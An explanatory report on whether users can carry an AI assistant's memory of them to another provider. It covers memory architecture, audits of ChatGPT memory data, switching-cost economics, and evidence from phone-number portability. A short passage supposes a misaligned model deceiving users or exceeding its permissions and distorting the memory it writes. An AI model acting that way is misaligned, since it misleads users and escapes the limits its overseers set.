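# Portable AI memory: can users take what an assistant knows about them and leave a provider they no longer trust?

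## What does an AI assistant remember, and why does that make it hard to leave?

AI memory is information about a person, or about that person's work, that an AI assistant keeps between sessions and uses later. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had it since 2024, and its main rivals, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have it too. Someone who mentions an allergy once need not mention it again. If someone has spent a year describing a business or an illness to one assistant, a rival's assistant would start without any of that information. Portable memory would let the user move it to another company's assistant. That would be convenient for anyone who likes to shop around, but it matters much more to a user who has stopped trusting the company that runs the assistant, or the AI model inside it, and would otherwise have to start again from nothing.

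### Where the personal data sits

An assistant's answers come from a language model, which consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer sets during training. Chatting almost never changes these numbers, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), a guide to AI memory from the law firm ZwillGen. The model can use what was said earlier in a conversation because the software around it sends that text, or a summary of it, with each new message. The text a model can take in at one time is called its context window.

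The software has to retrieve information from older conversations before the model can use it. Suppose a user mentions that she can't eat gluten, and months later asks where to have dinner. The software can turn her question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that a computer can search for texts with a similar meaning. It compares that list with the embeddings of its stored notes, finds the one about gluten, and puts the note into the context window beside the question. The model then answers as if it had remembered. The model itself hasn't changed, and a different model could read the same note, though it might not use it equally well.

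Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which includes the tools for searching the web or running code, the memory, the user's files, and the permissions that limit what the agent may do. The Initiative, which works with service providers on ways to move personal data, points out that an ordinary chatbot with memory has always been an agent by this definition.

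Personal data is almost entirely in the harness. In principle, this makes it easier to move, because nobody has to extract one person's details from a trained model. But the big companies ship the model and the harness as a single product. The Data Transfer Initiative can say where chat histories are and could write a clean format for them, but it finds the location of the richer data that customizes an agent unclear.

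### What builds up, and who writes it

The simplest layer of an assistant's memory is the transcript of its conversations with the user, who can scroll back through it. The transcript gets long. Across the 1,057 ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Hoque analyzed in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), the median user had held 75 conversations and typed 427 prompts.

Saved memories are short notes drawn from those conversations, such as "user is vegetarian". A user can ask for one, but the model writes most of them unprompted. Users can read the list and delete entries from it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, however, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place.

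An assistant may also hold an inferred profile, which is what the service concludes about a person rather than what the person told it or did while using it. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) describes assistants turning their accumulated records into a picture of each user's interests, preferences, goals and beliefs. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains how ChatGPT's version developed. The 2024 system wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes memory from many past chats. Since June 2026 a stronger version has been able to do this without the old list of notes. It also revises memories as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July". The user sees a summary of this profile, but OpenAI says the summary is incomplete. It can leave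 out minor details, material that doesn't suit a summary, and anything ChatGPT learned from sources it doesn't list one by one.

Anthropic has made nearly the opposite change. Claude used to summarize a user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it now saves separate topics during the conversation, and the settings page lists everything it remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026) describes these topics as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. If both companies describe their products accurately, a Claude user can inspect everything that would have to move, while a ChatGPT user on the newer system can inspect only an outline.

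Instructions are easier to move. ChatGPT's custom instructions are text that the user writes and can reread at any time, and programmers keep similar files for their coding agents. Learned procedures are harder. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) divides agent memory into episodes (what happened in a task), facts, and procedures (how to do a recurring job). The agent can write all of these, and so can the user, other agents, or an employer that publishes rules. In the paper's example, a coding agent learns from a failure never to copy one service's test configuration into the live system. If that lesson is stored in one developer's tool, teammates can't see it, and it disappears when the developer changes tools. The paper adds that such memories are often hard to inspect. A user may therefore not know that leaving a provider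 means losing them.

Users already have most of the material in their files and connected accounts, since the originals stay in Gmail or on a disk. Other people wrote much of it. Users may not have what the assistant has derived from this material. OpenAI says ChatGPT can create new memories from connected apps with the user's permission. Disconnecting an app stops further access to it but does not delete past conversations that used its contents.

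The last layer is the model's weights. If a personal account has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models. The developer's training process writes this layer, and users cannot read it or separate out their own contribution. Losing access to it should matter least to a departing user, because one person's chats are a tiny part of what shapes a model that serves everybody, and the personalization in its answers comes from the harness. But leaving does not undo the training, so a privacy concern remains.

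### Eighty people's ChatGPT memories

Researchers have been able to study real memories because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) asked 300 ChatGPT users to request their data and donate it. They recruited these users through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the data of 80 of these people, nearly all from the United States and Europe, for traces of the internal tool that ChatGPT used to write memories. They found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 prompts, an average of about one entry for every eleven prompts.

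ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without being asked. The researchers checked the message just before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget", and found such a word before 84 entries (4%). A keyword search misses requests in unusual wording, so the true share of requests could be somewhat higher, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion that most entries were unrequested. The larger audit by Zaman and Hoque, which covered users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, allowed for typing errors and searched for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English. It also found that more than 95% of entries were unrequested.

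Dash and colleagues classed 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition. About 7% held data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. The classification was done by a language model, GPT-4o, which agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time on average. The 28% may also be low because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and a strict reader could argue that nearly every note in a named account qualifies.

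The team also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and GPT-4o and the humans agreed on this 93% of the time. The category is broad, and almost three quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be a preference or a goal as well as a deeper longing. But one of the paper's examples is a note that a named user fears failure, particularly in big career decisions. Few people would think to tell a new assistant this about themselves, and many might not want it transferred.

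The paper reports that 84% of ChatGPT's memories are grounded in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of words in a memory that also occurred in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry is 47%. In a more informative test, GPT-4o rated whether each entry followed from the history. It classed 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings are undeserved, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others reflect inferences that went too far, as when a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana." Zaman and Hoque report a more worrying kind of inference, in which passing symptoms became lasting diagnostic traits.

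So most of this memory is material that users supplied themselves and could, in theory, type out again for another assistant. But they would first have to know what it contained, and they had asked the assistant to save hardly any of it. Both audits examined the older saved notes, not the profile that OpenAI now composes in the background. That profile draws on more conversations and involves more synthesis, so inferences could well make up a larger share of it.

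### What leaving costs

OpenAI illustrates the value of memory with an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the user's own camera, housing and flashes and names the trigger to buy. OpenAI picked the example to advertise the feature, and the photographer could get most of the same benefit by typing one sentence about the equipment. But a user who loses the memory has to do this for every subject, and has to notice each time that the assistant lacks information it used to have.

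Economists call this kind of loss a switching cost, meaning the money, time, function or comfort a customer gives up by changing provider. A household that changes its video service and has to rebuild its watchlist faces a small one. Some AI users would also lose an assistant they have grown attached to. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep people with a provider they would otherwise leave. For example, a photographer may prefer another brand's camera but keep the old one because they own six lenses that fit only that camera.

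Portability, interoperability and multi-homing can each make users less dependent on one provider. Portability is the ability to take data or an identifier out of one service and use it in another, such as by exporting an address book from one email program and loading it into the next. Interoperability means that two services work together continuously, as when people with Gmail and Outlook accounts write to each other. Multi-homing is using several competing providers at once, as a passenger does when comparing prices on two ride-hailing apps. Many people could multi-home with AI assistants too, but memory makes it less attractive because each assistant sees only part of the person's life.

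Agents that act through a user's accounts make leaving harder still. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). They can send email and make purchases, and in December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also reach a user's email, logins and calendar, as Parvez notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). For each connection, the user has to decide what the agent may read and do. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the settings for this in ChatGPT. Even with a perfect copy of the memory, someone who leaves has to connect every account again elsewhere, decide again how far to trust the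 new agent with each, and remember to shut off the old one.

The difficulty of leaving matters more when a provider is misaligned, meaning it acts against its users or the public, than when users simply want a better product. "Misaligned" can describe two different problems. First, the company's aims may diverge from its users' interests. For example, it might build a profile to give better answers and then use it to sell advertising. Yang and Iqbal note that earlier computing platforms readily put such profiles to other uses, and that agents are beginning to carry advertising and tracking services. Second, the model may behave in ways it should not, such as deceiving users or going beyond its permissions, perhaps against the company's own wishes.

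Whether a user distrusts the company or the model affects what they can safely take along. A user who distrusts the company still depends on it to hand over a full and honest copy. If the problem is the model, even a complete copy may be suspect, because that model turned the user's history into stored memory. The next model to use that memory would start from its predecessor's account of the person.

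## How is the ability to leave supposed to discipline a provider?

The usual argument for portability is that a company that treats its customers badly risks losing them, and the risk grows as leaving gets easier. The argument is mostly sound, but economists have studied it since the 1980s and found that the effect of easier switching on prices is ambiguous. A company can charge more to customers who can't easily leave, but that also makes it compete harder to win them in the first place.

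Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says switching costs arise when a customer makes an investment in one seller that she would have to repeat with another, such as the time spent telling an assistant about a business. Sellers rarely commit themselves to future prices or quality, so once a customer has invested, the seller has some power over her. Sellers anticipate this and compete for new customers with introductory offers. Much of the literature is about whether this early competition makes up for the later power.

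### A bargain, then a rip-off

The basic model in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, has two firms, one customer and two periods. Suppose two companies offer equally good assistants, and serving a customer costs either company $10 a year. Switching companies after the first year costs the customer $6 in lost time and function. Neither company can commit in the first year to a price for the second.

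In the second year, the rival can offer a price as low as $10, but switching would cost the customer another $6, for a total of $16. Her present company can therefore keep her by charging just under $16, for a profit of almost $6. In the first year, both companies anticipate this profit, so each would accept a loss of up to $6 to win her, and they undercut each other until the first price is $4. She pays $4 and then $16, for the same $20 total she would have paid at $10 a year with no switching cost.

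In general, if the service costs *c*₁ to provide in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and the switching cost is *s*, the prices are *c*₁ − *s* and *c*₂ + *s*. The customer pays *c*₁ + *c*₂ in total, regardless of the switching cost. She gets the first-period discount even if she isn't far-sighted, because the companies foresee what they can charge her later.

Now suppose portability cuts the switching cost to $2. The second-year price falls to $12 and the first-year price rises to $8, so the total is still $20. A regulator who looked only at the second year would report a saving of $4 and miss the $4 increase in the first.

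Customers who are already locked in when portability arrives do gain, but only once. They got the $4 bargain and now pay $12 instead of $16, at the expense of a company that was counting on the higher price. The economist Rhodes similarly finds that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than in the long run.

### When cheaper switching does lower the bill

The total stays at $20 only if companies hand back all of their future profit as a discount. Suppose competition for new customers is weaker, and they hand back half.

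| Switching cost | Total if companies hand back all future profit | Total if they hand back half |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 + $10 = $20 | $10 + $10 = $20 |
| $2 | $8 + $12 = $20 | $9 + $12 = $21 |
| $6 | $4 + $16 = $20 | $7 + $16 = $23 |

With half handed back, portability that cuts the switching cost from $6 to $2 saves the customer $2 overall. There are good reasons to expect companies to hand back only part of the profit. Klemperer explains that companies with established customers often concentrate on them and don't pursue their rivals' customers very aggressively. A company that loses a sale today can still hope to win some of its rival's less attached customers later, so it has less reason to bid as much as it can now. Companies may also spend the future profit on advertising, which uses up the money without doing much for the customer.

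Another obstacle is that prices seldom go below zero, which matters for assistants that people can start using for free. Suppose serving a customer costs $3 a year instead of $10, and the switching cost is again $6. Full competition would push the first year's price to minus $3, so the company would have to pay people to join. Farrell and Klemperer warn that very low introductory prices can attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends. If the price stops at zero, the customer pays nothing in the first year and $9 in the second, for two years of service that cost $6 to provide. Cutting the switching cost to $3 lowers the second year's price to $6 and leaves the first at zero, so she keeps the whole $3 saving. In a more elaborate model, Jeon, Menicucci and Nasr find that, if companies don't change how compatible their products are, data portability benefits consumers only when prices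 would otherwise fall below zero.

A company that can't lower its price below zero can still compete by offering free extras. Jeon and Menicucci find that portability makes companies compete harder for captive customers, but also leads them to give away less before those customers are locked in. Whether customers gain overall depends on how much value they get from what companies spend on giveaways. In the example, an extra that costs the company $3 and is worth $3 to the customer fully compensates her. If it is worth only $1 to her, she is still $2 behind, and portability would help.

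The example also lets a company charge newcomers $4 and old customers $16 at the same time. A company with one published price, such as a flat monthly subscription, has to compromise, because any discount for newcomers also goes to its existing customers. Companies with many captive customers lean toward the high price, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. Newcomers who understand this find a price cut less attractive, since a company that wins many customers now will have more reason to charge them high prices later. In *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer modeled two firms over an unlimited number of periods, with new customers arriving and old ones leaving. Prices and profits in their model were higher than in a market without switching costs.

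Even when a company charges everyone the same price, though, easier switching pushes that price both up and down. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, points out that a new customer who may soon leave is worth less to a company, and that the company needs less of a discount to attract its rival's customers, both of which raise the price. The company's existing customers are also more willing to leave, which lowers it. The net effect depends partly on how many customers are new. Viard found that prices fell when American businesses became able to keep their toll-free numbers after switching carriers.

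Cabral (2012), in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, is more skeptical that switching costs raise prices. A two-period model has an artificial beginning and end, which can distort the balance between bargains and rip-offs. In Cabral's model, two firms compete for the same buyer forever. Each can charge its current customers and its rival's customers different prices, and the buyer's tastes vary, so she sometimes switches. When the switching cost is small, her current seller charges a little more and the rival a little less. Either is about equally likely to make the sale, so these changes roughly cancel out. But both firms also cut their prices to have her as a customer next time, so the average price falls. When the switching cost is large, she nearly always stays, so the average price she pays is close to her current seller's high price. Switching costs are also more likely to raise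 prices when one firm's product is much better, unless the firms care a great deal about future profits.

Cabral also finds that when switching costs are small, each firm gains by making its own product harder to leave, but both lose if both do it. Companies might therefore resist portability that would benefit all of them.

The theory mostly favors portability. Klemperer favors a cautious policy of making products compatible, but acknowledges that there is little convincing evidence on whether switching costs raise profits. For AI assistants, portability is most likely to lower users' bills if memory becomes so valuable that hardly anyone leaves, or if one company's product is far ahead. If several similar companies are competing for new users, less generous introductory offers could cancel out much of the gain.

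### Paying in quality

Users who fear a misaligned provider probably worry less about the price than about what the service does to them. Farrell and Klemperer note that companies can exploit captive customers with low quality as well as high prices. A promise about price doesn't prevent low quality if a contract can't specify future quality.

Suppose both companies charge $10, either service is worth $30 a year to the user, and switching would cost her $6. Her current provider can let the value of its service fall to just over $24 before she would gain by switching. It might show her more advertising, recommend products because their sellers pay for it, or spend less on correcting the model's errors. If portability cuts the switching cost to $2, the value can fall only to about $28.

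In the pricing example, the customer gets her money back in advance through a discount. Such discounts compensate her much less well for poor quality. When a company overcharges her by $6, competition could force it to return the full $6. But if using her profile for advertising does her $6 worth of harm and earns the company $2, even fierce competition can return only $2. A discount to the user also doesn't compensate other people whom the assistant harms, and she may have no reason to leave on their account.

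Given the choice, a company would rather take the $6 in cash. It is more likely to let quality decline when it can't easily raise the price, as with a free plan. Sometimes nobody at the company decides on the decline, which could well be the case when the model misbehaves.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman assumed that any company or organization will sometimes let its standards slip, and asked how its managers find out and what makes them put things right. Customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain to the managers or anyone else who will listen, which he called voice. When customers leave, managers see revenue fall but may not learn why. A complaint can explain the problem, but it takes effort to make and managers can ignore it.

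Customers can also leave too quickly. If they all left at the first lapse, the company might fail before it could fix the problem. Hirschman thought it best to have a mix of alert customers, whose departure warns the company, and inert ones, whose continued payments give it time to recover.

The alert customers are often the ones a company most needs to hear from. People who care most about quality have the most to gain from going elsewhere, and they would also complain the loudest if they stayed. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers had moved to the trucks, so the managers no longer heard from them, and public money covered the lost revenue. Something similar could happen with AI memory. The first people to export theirs would probably be those who read the privacy settings, and a provider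 might be happy to see them go.

Hirschman also argued that a complaint carries more weight when the customer can credibly threaten to leave, so locking users in would keep critics but weaken their complaints. Portability would strengthen complaints but draw away some of the people who make them, and which effect is larger will vary by market. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which complaints are more likely in concentrated markets, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. People tweeted more when quality declined. If AI assistants are like airlines in this respect, a market with a few big providers should produce plenty of complaints, though the providers may not act on them.

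Hirschman also described a case in which many customers leave and nothing improves. Suppose three companies sell products with the same defect, and each loses a tenth of its customers every year to the other two, where they find the defect again. If the flows are equal, each company gains as many customers as it loses, and its revenue doesn't fall. The customers keep looking for a better product that nobody sells, and might do better to stay and complain. AI companies that train their models in similar ways, or make money in the same way, could end up trading dissatisfied users like this.

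### What exit needs

The prospect of losing users can restrain a provider only if users notice that something is wrong. Farrell and Klemperer assume that customers know the quality of every firm's product, even before buying any. That assumption may be reasonable for printer ink, but it is a strong one for an assistant whose advice has become slightly slanted.

There also has to be an option that is better in the respect that made the user want to leave. In the pricing example, the rival's $10 offer stops the company from charging more than $16. If the rival could not serve her for less than $14, the company could charge up to $20.

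Moving to another provider has to be easy. This is the condition that portable memory addresses, though only in part, since losing the memory is just one of the obstacles to leaving.

Finally, losing the user has to hurt the provider. In the example, it costs the company almost $6 in profit. But a user on a free plan may cost more to serve than she brings in, in which case her departure saves the company money, unless it hoped to sell her something later or values her data.

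The ability to leave can discipline a provider even if few people leave. In the two-period example nobody switches, because the company sets its price just low enough to prevent it. A low switching rate can therefore mean either that customers are stuck or that the company treats them well enough to keep them. Finding out which requires looking at how prices and quality changed when leaving became easier.

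## Did keeping one's phone number make phone companies compete?

In 1997, Singapore made it easier to leave a mobile phone company by letting customers keep their numbers, and many other countries followed over the next two decades. Because countries made the change in different years and under different rules, economists can compare prices before and after it, and between countries. Most of their studies find that prices fell, usually by less than 15%. But the study with the widest coverage found that operators' profits rose. In Peru, hardly anyone used the new right for years.

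### How a number moves between companies

Phone companies used to route calls by the digits of the number. American toll-free numbers began with 800, and from 1986 the next three digits identified the long-distance company that carried the call, as Viard explains. A mail-order firm that had printed its number in every catalog had to give up that number to change companies.

When customers can keep their numbers, a database records which company serves each number, and the caller's network checks the database before connecting the call. A decree from Uruguay's industry ministry, MIEM, defines such a scheme, in which the operator where the call starts must first check its own working database. A neutral administrator may also act as an intermediary between the old company and the new one. Cleartech's *Regulated Products for the Telecom Market* describes the company's work in this role in Uruguay.

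In the United States, the customer applies to her new carrier, which passes the request to the old one through the shared system. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) reports that a transfer normally took two to three hours when the country introduced mobile portability in November 2003. It adds that no carrier could have offered portability alone, because the system needs both the customer's old carrier and her new one.

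Regulators also had to decide who would build the system. For toll-free numbers, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered local phone companies, which were independent of the long-distance companies, to install new switching equipment by May 1993. The technology had been available since 1987, but a court had ruled that it belonged to AT&T, which carried most toll-free calls. Viard concludes that the ruling delayed portability, and the lower prices that came with it, by six years. In Uruguay, mobile operators had to complete transfers within three days and pay for them, according to Inside Telecom's *Uruguay launches Mobile Number Portability*.

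A phone number is much easier to move than an assistant's memory. The customer knows the number, so the old company can't hand over an incomplete or distorted copy, and the number works the same way on every network.

### Toll-free calls in the 1990s

Viard studied 219 contracts that AT&T offered to large businesses between 1990 and 1994, each bundling several kinds of calls. Average call prices in these contracts were 4.4% lower after toll-free numbers became portable. Toll-free service made up only about 31% of the average contract, so Viard estimates that its price fell by about 14%. AT&T's and MCI's rates for toll-free service sold separately fell by a similar amount.

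Portability had no significant effect on the price of ordinary long-distance calls, for which businesses had always been able to change companies without changing their numbers. In contracts that included toll-free service, prices fell by 3.4% between the FCC's decision in August 1991 and the start of portability, and by another 4.4% afterward. The early drop apparently occurred because AT&T and its customers anticipated portability.

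The biggest customers gained the most. Each doubling of contract size cut AT&T's margin by a further 2.4%, which makes sense if large businesses had found it hardest to change their numbers.

Two rules probably helped. AT&T had to charge new and existing customers the same price, so it couldn't save its best offers for newcomers. The FCC also let customers cancel contracts still running when portability began. Contracts lasted 3.7 years on average, so without the second rule many businesses would have had a portable number but no right to leave. The study has gaps, because Viard had no full record of how many customers switched and had to estimate the mix of calls in each contract. Large businesses also have more reason than households to shop around to save a few percent.

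### Mobile phones in the United States, Europe and Chile

Number portability helped Americans on large mobile plans much more than those on small ones. Park found in *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (2011) that monthly prices fell by $10.29 (6.8%) on plans with the most minutes, $3.64 (4.8%) on medium plans and only $0.19 (1%) on the smallest. In an earlier version, a 2005 working paper, Park estimated the falls at $8.00, $3.30 and $0.50, and suggested that carriers had been charging more to groups of customers who found it hard to switch. If so, portability mostly removed an extra charge that heavy users had been paying and light users largely had not.

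Chen and colleagues studied the same event using plans that carriers advertised in major American cities between January 2003 and June 2004. After adjusting for what each plan included, they found that prices fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. The fall shrank to 2.1% when they left out the first two months and the last one, so the estimate depends heavily on those three months. Portability began nationwide on the same day, so no American city could serve as a comparison. The study allows for a steady trend in prices, but anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. It also can't show whether carriers gave existing customers the prices they advertised to new ones.

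The European Commission required most countries in Europe to introduce portability, which makes it less likely that each government picked a moment when prices were already falling. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, used quarterly data from 47 operators in 15 countries between 1999 and 2006 and found that portability lowered prices by at least 4.15%. They also estimate that consumers gained at least €2.15 per person per quarter, or €880 million in total. The estimated gain is less certain than the price effect because it depends on an estimate of how much people would have been willing to pay. It accounts for 15% of consumers' overall gains in those years, so most of the improvement had other causes.

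In *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry*, Ale (2013) used Chilean customers' bills and found that the average price fell by 7.2% after a reform in 2012. Operators also reduced their introductory discounts, as the theory predicts, but not by enough to keep the average price from falling.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in Chilean prices came from portability. Oré Mónago points out in *The effect of switching costs on prices* that the data covered only one company's customers. Other changes could also have lowered prices. The reform freed customers from contract restrictions, and RCR Wireless' *Number portability helps lower telecom prices in Chile* mentions a ban on selling phones that worked with only one operator and the arrival of new competitors such as Virgin Mobile. In the same year, Chile's antitrust authorities stopped operators from charging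 more for calls to rival networks, a decision analyzed in *The Ban of Off-Net/On-Net Price Discrimination in Chile* (Saavedra, Willington and Agostini, 2020).

### Slow transfers and locked phones

Whether portability lowered prices seems to have depended on how quickly operators moved numbers. Lyons (2010), in *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, compared operators' average revenue per minute of calls in 30 countries between 1999 and early 2006. In countries that required operators to move a number within five days or less, prices fell by 7.7% to 9.0% in the short run and by 12.4% to 14.5% in the long run. The effect took about a year to appear. Where the limit was six days or more, Lyons found no significant change. The limits ranged from two hours in Ireland and Australia to nine days in Britain and 30 in France.

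Lyons chose the five-day threshold to get enough observations on each side of it, so the fifth day may have no special significance. The study used official limits on transfer times because most countries didn't publish the actual times. A regulator that insists on fast transfers may also be strict with operators in other ways, and Lyons had no data to rule that out. The study by Cho and colleagues covers the same years and much of the same continent, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence that portability lowers prices.

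There is some direct evidence that delays discourage people from transferring their numbers. Lyons cites a British study from the first years of portability, when a transfer took 25 days on average and only 12% of households that changed operator kept their number. After the average fell to five days, 18% of households and 80% of businesses that switched kept theirs, though awareness of portability may also have grown. The figures cover only customers who switched, and those who cared most about their number may have stayed with their operator.

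In Peru, a five-day limit was not enough. The country introduced portability in 2010, but operators could still sell phones that worked only on their own networks and tie customers to long contracts. In July 2014 the regulator cut the transfer time to one business day. From January 2015 it banned the sale of locked phones and required operators to offer an alternative to fixed-term contracts. Oré Mónago gives the number of lines that moved, here set against the approximate number of lines in each country:

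| Country and period | Lines that moved | Share of all lines |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, more than three years to 2014 | 269,000 | 1% |
| Peru, 2015 alone | 877,000 | 3% |
| Colombia, first two years | 1.3 million | 2% |
| Chile, first two and a half years | 2.5 million | 9% |

Chile and Colombia took further steps against lock-in much sooner than Peru. In Peru, switching increased after transfers became faster, then rose sharply when operators had to sell unlocked phones. A new operator had also just entered a market in which two companies held 94% of customers, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. Oré Mónago estimates that the 2015 policy lowered the price per minute by 9.4%, but the estimate is statistically weak.

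### Who gained customers?

More switching does not always bring lower prices. According to Lyons's summary of a study by Kim, number portability in South Korea cut the average cost of switching by more than 35%, and more customers of the largest operators switched. But monthly fees kept falling by about 7% a year, with no obvious change when portability began, and the price per minute hardly moved.

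Market shares don't simply follow prices either. Chen and colleagues found that AT&T and Verizon cut their advertised prices in the United States by almost the same percentage. AT&T, which had the lowest customer ratings for service, lost market share in 24 of 25 cities, and its average loss across all 25 was 4.2 percentage points. Verizon, which had the highest ratings, gained 1.3 points on average, but that average depends heavily on Portland, where its share rose by 14.8 points. Without Portland, the average gain would be only 0.7 points.

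This suggests that portability can make providers lose customers over poor quality as well as high prices, which matters to users who worry about a misaligned provider. But slanted advice is harder to notice than a dropped call, and AT&T's customers had a better network to move to.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that larger carriers cut their prices more. A simple comparison shows no significant difference by size, but good service could hide one by both attracting customers and supporting a high price. They therefore predicted each carrier's share from whether it was operating in the old territory of the regional phone company it came from. Using these predictions, they estimate that a carrier with an extra 18 points of market share cut its prices by a further 6.4%. Keller, Miller and Wei's preliminary study of 52 countries, *A steady state approach to a network externality market with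 switching costs* (2010), similarly finds that companies facing large rivals responded less aggressively.

Even within one market, whether concentration rises or falls can depend on how it is measured. *An Examination of Numerical Portability in Mobile Communication in Uruguay* (Gandelman, Roldán and Viera, 2025) found that the largest operators' combined share of subscribers rose while their combined share of data traffic fell.

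### Operators that earned more

*Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022) finds nearly the opposite about prices in a much larger sample of 563 operators in 178 countries between 2000 and 2017. Countries introduced portability at different times, so the researchers could compare operators that already had to offer it with those that did not. Among companies selling both prepaid and postpaid plans, average revenue per customer rose by 16% after portability. Revenue per prepaid customer also rose by 16%, while revenue per postpaid customer barely changed. Operating profit rose by about $47 million a quarter. The researchers report similar results without the countries that never adopted portability.

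They attribute this to how operators recruit customers. Prepaid plans are cheap and require no long contract, so operators use them to attract people they hope to move later to more profitable postpaid plans, which are billed monthly. When switching operators is difficult, operators therefore compete harder on prepaid prices.

Suppose that without switching costs, competition would set prices at $10 for prepaid and $20 for postpaid, because customers see bigger differences between companies' postpaid plans. Suppose also that neither plan costs anything to supply and that everyone values postpaid at $20 more than prepaid. With high switching costs, the formulas in *Out of the Trap* give prices of $5 for prepaid and $20 for postpaid. Companies discount prepaid by $5 to win customers, but can't recover the discount by charging more for postpaid, because customers could stay on prepaid. When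 customers can switch freely, companies have less reason to offer the discount, and the prepaid price returns to $10. The two prices then add up to $30 instead of $25. In this model, portability raises that total whenever companies' premium plans differ from each other more than their basic plans do.

But revenue per customer can rise even when prices fall. Suppose a customer who used to talk for 100 minutes a month at 20 cents a minute now talks for 130 minutes at 18 cents. The price has fallen by 10%, but her bill has risen by 17%, from $20 to $23.40. Lyons measured revenue per minute, so both studies could be right. Abolfathi and colleagues defend revenue per customer as the best available measure for comparing complicated plans. It does show that operators' income held up, but not that customers got a worse deal. Higher profits don't show that either, since operators can earn more when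 people use their phones more.

If prepaid plans did become more expensive, though, the increase hurt people on tight budgets who never meant to upgrade. The equivalent for AI assistants would be a less generous free plan.

### Callers who no longer know the price

Portability can also raise costs for people who aren't switching. Mobile operators charge a fee for completing calls from other networks, and the caller's phone company may pass it on to the caller. Before portability, callers could tell from the first digits which network they were calling. In New Zealand, for example, 021 meant Vodafone and 025 meant Telecom. Once customers can take their numbers to another company, those digits no longer identify the network.

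Buehler and Haucap (2003), in *Mobile Number Portability*, modeled how number portability affects people calling two mobile networks from landlines. If callers know only the average fee, an operator that raises its own fee keeps all the extra revenue per call but shares the resulting drop in calls with its rival. Each operator therefore charges more than it would if callers knew each network's fee.

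In the model, *m* is the price at which people would stop calling, and *c* is the cost of completing a call. The fee is (*m* + *c*)/2 before portability and (2*m* + *c*)/3 afterward. If *m* is 30 cents and *c* is 6 cents, the fee rises from 18 cents to 22. The 18-cent fee is already the monopoly price, because only one network can connect a call to a given customer.

Landline callers always lose in this model. Mobile customers no longer have to change numbers when they switch operators, but they may pay higher subscription fees, because operators had been using income from incoming calls to subsidize those fees. The established operator loses, the newcomer gains, and society as a whole could do either. The model leaves out calls between mobile phones. Lyons adds that higher fees are a particular risk when regulators don't control them and callers can't tell which network they are reaching,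 so a regulator can address this risk without giving up portability.

### New reasons to stay

Operators can also respond by giving customers other reasons not to leave. In Uruguay they increased the share of customers on postpaid contracts, which Gandelman and colleagues describe as a new barrier that partly offset the one portability had removed. Abolfathi and colleagues also find a shift toward postpaid of about 6% in their global sample, but they attribute it to the higher price of prepaid plans. Both explanations could be correct, and a long contract can keep customers from leaving whatever their reason for signing it. American carriers did not react this way, at least at first. Chen and colleagues found that two-year contracts made up 54.2% of advertised plans before portability and 54.7% after.

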